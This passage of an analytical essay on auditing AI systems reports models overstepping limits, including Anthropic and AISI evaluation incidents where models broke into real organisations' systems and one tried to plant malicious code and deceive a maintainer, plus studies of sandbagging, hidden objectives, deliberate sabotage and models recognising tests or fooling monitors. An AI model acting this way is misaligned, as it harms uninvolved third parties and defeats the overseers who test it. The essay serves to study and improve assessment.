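Updates to the model itself are harder to judge, because a newer model may be better or worse. Anthropic rebuilt one of its 2026 hacking incidents as a simulation and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved badly in about 30% of runs. In AISI's simulations, by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with other people's software without authorisation more often than the company's previous models did. A favourable report on one model therefore gives only a rough idea of how the next will behave.

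New models arrive much more often than once a year. An auditor who signed an annual report on Anthropic in January 2026 would have seen an early version of Opus 4.6. By September, with four months left before the next audit, the company had added Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI went from the release of GPT-5.6 to outside tests of GPT-6 Astra in under three months.

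Abilities grow quickly too. METR measures them by time horizon, the length of task, in the working time of a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time for largely software tasks at about 3.6 months. At that rate, models handle tasks ten times as long by the time an annual audit comes up for renewal:

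2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days since 2023, or roughly sevenfold growth a year. METR has added harder tasks since then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but both are fast for systems audited only once a year.

The length of task a model can complete matters most when a favourable conclusion depends on what the model cannot do. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. Those abilities are growing quickly, with task length doubling every few months. Task length does not measure danger, however, and the bank's auditor could reasonably ignore it, because a model that can work ten times as long is not ten times as likely to pay the wrong customer.

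Assessment itself uses up some of this time. Anthropic's August report covers the situation on 15 July and came out on 14 August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days (about one doubling) after the date it refers to. METR had extensive access to private data, and careful work takes time, but an early warning loses much of its value when it arrives nearly four months late.

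Tests and criteria also go out of date. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of research ability have saturated, meaning that models score too high for further gains to show. Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The company says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a customer comparing the February and August reports could easily miss that "below the threshold" means something different in each.

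### What it costs to keep an assessment current

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the assumptions under which it holds, called validity conditions, and to lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. For the bank, the list might name the model version, the tools the assistant can use, the payment limit and the types of customer. The list takes little effort to write, but there is more work afterwards, because somebody has to watch for changes and withdraw the report. A report that lapses every few weeks is also awkward for an insurer who wants to write a one-year policy.

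How often would it lapse? Suppose that changes big enough to void the report arrive at random, four times a year on average. If the average number of changes between one review and the next is n, the share of the time during which the latest report still describes the current system is:

(1 − e^(−n)) / n

The costs in the table are based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a basic (AAL-1) assessment. The rate of change is illustrative, each assessment is assumed to take no time, and repeat assessments would probably be cheaper than the first.

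| Reviews a year | Average changes between reviews | Share of the year the report is current | Cost a year (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% | 0.3–0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 43% | 0.6–1.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 63% | 1.2–2.4 |
| 12 | 1/3 | 85% | 3.6–7.2 |

An annual audit is current for about three months of the year. Twelve monthly audits cost twelve times as much, and together they are current for a little over three times as much of the year.

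Event-triggered review makes better use of the money, because the assessor comes back only when something has changed. If each review takes three weeks and changes are 13 weeks apart on average, the report is current for 13 weeks out of every 16, or 81% of the time, and the reviews cost one to two million dollars a year. Quarterly audits cost more and keep the report current for less of the time. But if the report came out 16 weeks after the change, about as long as METR's took after Anthropic's cut-off date, it would be current only around 45% of the time.

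It is hard to decide which events should trigger a retest and to make sure the assessor hears about them. AISI suggests retesting when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when the developer makes a significant change such as linking the model to web search or letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and when outside advances let people get more out of the same model. Developers know about their own updates and could be required to report them, but nobody can report every new trick on a fraud forum, so someone has to search for those.

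That is the case for continuous monitoring. Some of it can be automated: a program can put the same few hundred questions to the bank's assistant every night and raise an alarm when the answers shift. This takes little effort, but it catches only changes that those questions reveal. Monitoring what goes on inside a company takes people. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, following models through training, evaluation and internal use. That is two person-years of work on one question, whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Covering that question all year at one developer would take six permanent staff, who would have no time left to examine risks from fraud or biological weapons.

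Monitors also miss things. When Anthropic replayed its hacking incidents to new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, they missed the most worrying one because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was only in a simulation. Separate monitors that can block an action as it happens caught such behaviour reliably. Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with automated checks of things that change every week. This seems sensible, and the bank could probably afford a small version of it. For a frontier developer, the main constraint may well be a shortage of qualified people.

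### When the test itself causes harm

Testers switch off the filters that protect the public product to learn the most that a model can do, and they sometimes give the model access to the open internet. In 2026, several models tested under these conditions acted against people who had no part in the test.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments online, although the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. In the most serious case,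 a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. In July Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they were reckless in pursuit of the task. Mythos 5 kept attacking in reruns that made the real internet easier to recognise, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

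AISI's incident happened between 25 and 28 July, while it was comparing seven models on a simulated network with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

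These counts don't give a general accident rate. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review led to a break-in, about one in 23,500, while one run in twelve at AISI involved unauthorised actions. But AISI ran a single hard challenge with internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules. Anthropic's total covers a wide variety of tests, most of which gave the model no reason to go outside the test environment.

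It is also debatable how much of this harm outside assessment caused. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own evaluation, so that incident belongs in the baseline risk. Anthropic would have tested its models for hacking ability with or without Irregular, perhaps in environments with different faults. AISI's incident is the clearest case of harm, or near-harm, added by an independent assessor.

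The bank example shows how to count such accidents. Suppose the assessor runs its fraud attempts on what it believes is a copy of the payments system, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that the system is live and pays out 500,000 dollars to strangers. That adds 10,000 dollars of expected harm and reduces the benefit of the assessment from about 76,000 dollars to 66,000, so it would still be worth doing. With a model that can break into other companies' networks, the possible damage is far larger and falls on people who never agreed to the test and may not find out about it.

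Some of the harm yielded new information. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and it now includes one. AISI likewise argues that it exists to uncover this sort of behaviour before more capable models are widely available. That is true, but a well-contained test could have revealed much of the same information without involving a stranger's software project.

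AISI and Anthropic have both tightened their procedures. AISI is building finer controls on internet access, monitoring that can block a model's actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks, and AISI intends to have METR review its own incidents. However, small non-profits will probably find the new requirements harder to meet than large firms do. Tighter network controls also make tests less realistic, so testers who restrict models too much will miss more flaws, even though they will cause fewer accidents.

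## How often do assessors find a serious flaw, and what does a clean result prove?

The bank example assumed a value of 60% for the detection rate, which is one of the factors in the product formula for repairs. The true rate is hard to measure on real systems because nobody knows how many flaws they contain. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant a flaw in a model, give the model to people who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often those people find it.

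### Finding a planted flaw

Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that most later work builds on in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model a hidden objective and trained it to conceal this. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the designers want. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is weak evidence about how often assessors would find other flaws.

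An AI agent can play a game repeatedly because it starts afresh each time, whereas a person knows the answer after playing once. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same game in 2025 with a chat window, tools for searching the training data and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings. It won 13% of the time, largely because it fixed on an early guess and stopped exploring alternatives. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, exposed 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person still had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

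AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues made them from the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to teach each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

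The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the target model to continue. How the flaw got into the model mattered just as much. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group is closest to a future frontier model. The agent was built on Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, so an agent built on one of today's best models would probably find more.

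The agent sometimes failed even when it had the evidence. In one case, it had summaries of test conversations that plainly described a model's growing enthusiasm, the planted behaviour, but mistook this for flattery. The agent also never used a simple text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs where it had one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of evidence in a blind trial of Anthropic's own pre-release audit. The team prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. The researcher judged all five correctly, but the automated auditor on its own flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded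 blatant sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but those records were lost among thousands of others when it compiled averages and a summary. The trial is reassuring about the easy case, since nobody had trained these models to hide what they were doing.

Detection rates can be far higher for simpler systems. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model with only query access to medical prediction models found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each flawed model always gave the same result, so there were effectively only 24 separate tests, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is 80% to 99%. The one flaw it missed was the smallest of its kind. An ordinary script written for the purpose found all 24, which suggests that detection is fairly easy when the auditor knows what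 kind of error to look for.

### False alarms

An assessor who calls every model dangerous will detect every dangerous one, so a high detection rate doesn't show that an assessor can tell dangerous models from sound ones. Neither the hidden-objective game nor AuditBench shows how often auditors would wrongly accuse a sound model. The game included no sound models, and AuditBench gives auditors ten guesses, nine of which can be wrong without penalty.

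In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by AISI, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect models that sandbag, or conceal their abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with distracting habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. Taylor and colleagues warn that a single team of auditors and a handful of models cannot yield a general detection rate.

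AI auditors also report flaws that don't exist. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor with no list of suspected quirks examined answers from models that had no planted quirk. It correctly concluded that there was no quirk in 8% to 53% of its attempts, depending on the instructions the model had received. Its usual accusation was that the model had a secret goal of maximising user engagement. That description is vague enough to fit most chatbots, so some of these alarms are less absurd than they look. A developer who receives several such reports may still be slower to act on the next one, even if it is correct.

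Anthropic cautions that it deliberately searches for interesting failures, so the rate at which even a genuine failure appears in its searches is a poor guide to its rate in use. How concerning the failure is depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise outside the test.

### How natural flaws differ

In most auditing games, the auditors know that there is something to find, whereas an assessor of a real model has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether there is. Planted flaws are also limited to what researchers have thought of, and a real model's worst flaw may be one that nobody has imagined. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planting a behaviour by narrow training changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, which may make the behaviour easier to find than a flaw that develops across much of the model over months of ordinary training.

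Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, as a malicious developer might. A model that came to sandbag by accident might reason about it in writing, where an auditor could read it. On balance, planted flaws are probably still easier to find. Anthropic's own audits missed one natural flaw, the recklessness behind its hacking incidents.

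The main obstacle to measuring how often assessors find natural flaws is that nobody has a complete list of them. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports 24 audits by AI agents of real software written in Rust. The agents filed 838 findings, and the judge, another AI model, rated only one as false, perhaps because a suspected software defect is much easier to confirm than a suspected motive. Three unguided audits by one model found 15, 19 and 28 defects that nobody had made public, and three by another model found 18, none and 14. The agents are clearly good at finding defects, but these counts can't be turned into a detection rate because the code might contain 30 such defects or 300.

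Researchers sometimes measure detection against flaws that someone has already confirmed. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) does this for errors in a test of AI agents, using 12 defects that the test's makers had acknowledged, and notes that more may remain. A rate measured this way is likely to be too high, because confirmed flaws are disproportionately the easy ones to find.

### When a model recognises the test

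All of these detection rates hold only if the flaw appears during the assessment. It may not appear if the model recognizes that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) had GPT-5.2 label its own conversations. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were mundane, such as exam-style questions or a request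 for a file called solution.py.

A model that can spot a test may still behave the same way in it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites mixed evidence on this. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found that such changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. When test awareness does change behavior, a model may behave well because it believes that someone is watching, which makes a clean result too reassuring. It may also behave badly because it believes that nothing in the test is real, as Anthropic's models apparently did when they attacked real companies.

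Safety training can make a clean result harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own. Covert behaviour fell after the training, but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving better when they noticed a test, and an assessor who only repeated the tests would count all of it as progress.

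*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. That was probably the right decision. But a model that never mentions the test may still be aware of it. Li and colleagues note that models which don't reason in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time, yet don't clearly behave as though they were unaware.

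More realistic tests help reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, results for these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. For AI agents, which need to run programs and look things up, they had another model simulate the tools' responses. A judge model asked to pick the real version from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Simulating the tools also eases the conflict between realism and containment, because the agent has no real systems to damage.

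The method works best where there is real use to copy. The bank could test its assistant on last month's conversations. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give the models. A capable model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however carefully the assessor disguised the rest. Clean results are therefore hardest to trust for the most serious risks.

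### When a model recognises the user

Models also adapt to who they think is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with 280 user identities in *User awareness in frontier models*, published by the research organisation Transluce in August 2026. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented people with the same employers, and the rest were other celebrities and members of the general public. The researchers gave Claude each identity through Claude Code, a programming tool that passes on the user's email address. They then asked it to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

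The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower out of ten. The shifts were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often than it did for the general public. With Emily Bender, a linguist, it treated them as suspicious 14 points more often. Askell's name lowered the confidence of 22 out of 24 models from six families.

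The models' written reasoning seldom revealed this. The user's identity appeared in it in 0.84% of trials in the main experiment, compared with up to 64% for earlier models such as GLM-4.6. It also rarely appears in the reasoning of the latest GPT and Claude models, although their behaviour still shifts.

Evaluation awareness can undermine any test that the model can recognise. User awareness is a problem even if the model takes the test for real use, because its behaviour may hold only for the people who appear in the test. Zhong and colleagues note that many alignment tests use made-up names and companies, and could miss behaviour that only a real and powerful person would trigger. Conversely, an assessor who logs in with a well-known name or a work address may see behaviour that no ordinary customer would get. The bank's assessor could deal with most of this with little extra work by running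 the same fraud attempts under various customer identities. The shifts measured so far are mostly too small to change the bank's expected losses much, and Zhong and colleagues do not find them obviously harmful, but they show that a model can treat people differently with no sign of it in its reasoning.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose none of this happens, and the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the assistant fails with probability p in each conversation, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

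(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a product used ten million times a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest compatible failure rate | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

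These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a system that causes many failures can still pass. With only the developer's safeguards, the bank's assistant causes 80 account takeovers and 500 mistaken payments in a million conversations. It would complete 3,000 realistic test conversations without a failure about 18% of the time. An assessor who looked only for takeovers would see none about 79% of the time, and would need about 37,500 conversations without a takeover to rule out a rate of 80 in a million.

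Assessors can do better by testing attacks instead of ordinary conversations. If 3,000 varied fraud attempts all fail, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to each attempt. If the bank faced 10,000 attempts a year (an illustrative figure), that would mean at most ten takeovers. However, the assessor then needs to know how many attempts to expect, and real attempts aren't a random sample, because fraudsters look for a trick that works and then repeat it.

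The tests also have to be independent of one another. Three thousand rewordings of the same ten tricks are closer to ten tests than to 3,000. Similarly, the 72 runs on the medical models amounted to only 24 independent tests.

Engineers met this problem long before modern AI. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how anybody could demonstrate that for a system that relied on complex software. Suppose the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about its reliability. With a constant failure rate, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

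t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 trouble-free hours there is an even chance of another 1,000. To get even odds of a billion trouble-free hours, the engineers would first have to observe a billion trouble-free hours, which would take about 114,000 years on a single machine.

Fixing faults helps less and less as testing continues, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. For one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, increasing the total testing time nearly twelvefold raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the confidence gained from earlier tests is lost whenever someone changes the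 software, which AI developers do every few weeks.

An observer can start with a favorable belief about the system instead of total ignorance, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief and little from the test. For some products the belief is justified, because the design is simple or differs very little from one with a long record. That is hard to argue for a new frontier model. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that it still held, although faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. With enough simulated testing, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are correct.

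### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a one-in-a-billion failure will still happen often if more than a billion people run agents all the time. Ruling out that rate by plain testing would take three billion clean runs, so several research groups are trying to estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to occur.

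One way is to extrapolate from a small sample of prompts. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in every ten thousand tries, and this probability differs from one prompt to the next. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured it for each prompt in a small sample, then used the trend among the ten riskiest to forecast the risk across a much larger number. From 900 prompts they forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader comparison, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method also assumes that the prompts in the test and in use come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. Being within a factor of ten is good for a forecast of something that has never happened, but a developer who expects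 1,000 failures a day still wouldn't know whether to prepare for 100 or 10,000.

Another way to estimate the rate of rare failures is to make them more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collecting harmful answers from it, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model is to give it compared with the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where plain sampling would usually find no failures. It is unreliable if the original model fails in ways that the unsafe version rarely does. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also warn that existing estimators can be biased or collapse to zero for the rarest events.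 An assessor could mistake an estimate of zero for evidence that the model is safe.

Anyone with access to the later traffic can check the forecasts from OpenAI's simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues predicted how often new models would misbehave in 20 ways, then compared their predictions with the rates after release. When a rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual hard prompts, counting only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods cover. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was out by a factor of 21. They expected that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search, but the actual rate was 35.2. Assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall, but less accurate for large changes, which assessors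 most need to know about.

Outside assessors rarely have a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and the typical error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This is encouraging for outsiders who assess chatbots, but nobody has shown that the method works for agents. Neither version can reliably detect very rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

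### How much to believe a clean result

The detection rate determines how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Take 1,000 models and suppose that 200 of them have a serious flaw, a prior probability of 20% (an illustrative figure). An assessor who would catch 42% of such flaws, as Anthropic's pooled agents did in the hidden-objective game, finds 84 of them and passes the other 116. If this assessor never raises a false alarm, the 800 sound models also pass. So 116 of the 916 models with a clean result are flawed, or about 13%. This is Bayes' rule, and in general, with d for the detection rate:

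probability of a flaw after a clean result = prior × (1 − d) / (prior × (1 − d) + 1 − prior)

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | AI agent on the hardest group of planted flaws | 16% |
| 42% | Pooled AI agents on the hidden objective | 13% |
| 58% | AI agent with its best tool | 10% |
| 90% | Assumed | 2% |

A fall from 20% to 13% is unlikely to change a decision about release, but a fall to 2% might. The detection rates in the first and third rows are also generous, because the agent had ten guesses at each flaw. A reader who starts with a higher estimate of the risk will also end with a higher one. With a prior of 50%, a clean result from the assessor with a 42% detection rate still leaves a 37% chance of a serious flaw.

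Evaluation awareness lowers the detection rate without anybody noticing. Suppose an assessor catches 90% of the serious flaws that show up in tests, but half of all serious flaws show up only in use. The true detection rate is then 45%. After a clean result, the chance of a serious flaw is 12%, rather than the 2% you would calculate from the assessor's record in auditing games.

False alarms also weaken a clean result. If the assessor that catches 42% of flawed models also flags one sound model in five, only 640 sound models pass, and the chance that a model with a clean result is flawed rises to 15%. About a third of the models this assessor flags are flawed. If it flagged 42% of sound models too, a clean result would leave the probability of a flaw at the original 20%. Even at its best, the AI auditor that looked for quirks flagged about half of the models that had none, so a detection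 rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

### What two teams can learn from their overlap

A clean result from a second assessor who also catches 42% of flaws would lower the probability that a serious flaw remains from 13% to about 8%, if the two assessors' misses are unrelated. Comparing two teams' findings can also give an estimate of how many flaws both missed.

Suppose one team reports 20 flaws, another reports 15, and 6 flaws are on both lists (illustrative figures again). The first team found 6 of the second team's 15, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the flaws there are, then its 20 flaws imply a total of 50:

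20 × 15 / 6 = 50

The two teams found 29 different flaws out of an estimated 50, which leaves about 21 that neither has seen. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If the teams had found 3 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 100.

Teams that use the same methods tend to find the same flaws, as do two AI auditors built on the same model. This makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too small. If the two teams had found 12 flaws in common because both worked from the same list of known tricks, the formula would give a total of 25 and only 2 unseen flaws, however many lay outside the list.

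Even teams that work separately can miss the same flaws, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software, where separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that one will work when another fails. The versions fail together more often than they would by chance, partly because the same inputs are difficult for all of them.

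The resulting error can be very large. For example, a system might have 20 obvious flaws and 80 subtle ones, and each of two teams might have an 80% chance of finding each obvious flaw and a 5% chance of finding each subtle one. Each team would then find about 20 flaws, and about 13 of them would be the same. The formula would give a total of 31 flaws, with 4 still unseen, when about 73 would actually be unseen, nearly all of them subtle.

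The bank could reduce the problem by choosing teams that work differently, such as one that attacks the assistant and another that reads its logs. But if the two teams hardly look at the same things, the overlap shrinks for that reason alone, and the estimate is too high.

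## Does it matter who pays the assessor and what it may see and publish?

A high detection rate does little to reduce risk if the assessor doesn't report what it finds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

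Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and sent the readings to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly 480 dollars) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile mill would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

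The experiment covered 473 factories, and a lottery put about half of them on new terms. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees regardless of the findings. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund tied pay to accuracy, giving 35,000 rupees to the least accurate quarter of auditors and 52,500 to the most accurate half.

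Near the end of the second year, the engineers ran these back-checks at factories in both groups. The percentages for the new terms follow from the regression estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

| | Usual terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the back-checks | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
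| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories on the new terms than at the others. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few factories on the usual terms had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had a record of violations. Factories also had good reason to care what an auditor wrote, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of them in the year before the study.

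The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but no comparison group got the other changes without them. The changes probably depend on one another. Central payment would achieve little if factories could still shop around for a lenient auditor, as would random assignment if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Duflo and colleagues can rule out that the new terms only attracted more honest auditors, because several audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more pollution where the new terms applied.

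Auditors on the usual terms reported about 35% as many violations as the back-checks found, and auditors on the new terms reported about 86%. If the assessor of the bank's assistant reported only 35% of the flaws it found, repairs would remove about 5% of the baseline risk instead of 15%, or $26,000 a year instead of $76,000. At 86%, repairs would remove about $65,000 a year. Nobody has measured the equivalent percentage for AI assessors.

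### Assessors who take no fee

Some of the best-known AI assessors don't take money from the companies they assess. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for the work it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Apollo Research takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned.

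An unpaid assessor still needs the company's cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR writes that its work relies on strong relationships with these companies, and that this affected its judgement calls. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, provided that flattering claims meet the same standard.

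The companies could also leave the project silently at any point before they approved the release of their private information. Suppose ten companies join such a project, three have a serious problem, and two of those three drop out. Readers would see one problem among eight companies and put the rate at about 13%, when it is really 30%. All four companies that METR names stayed in, but the report would not show whether any others had left.

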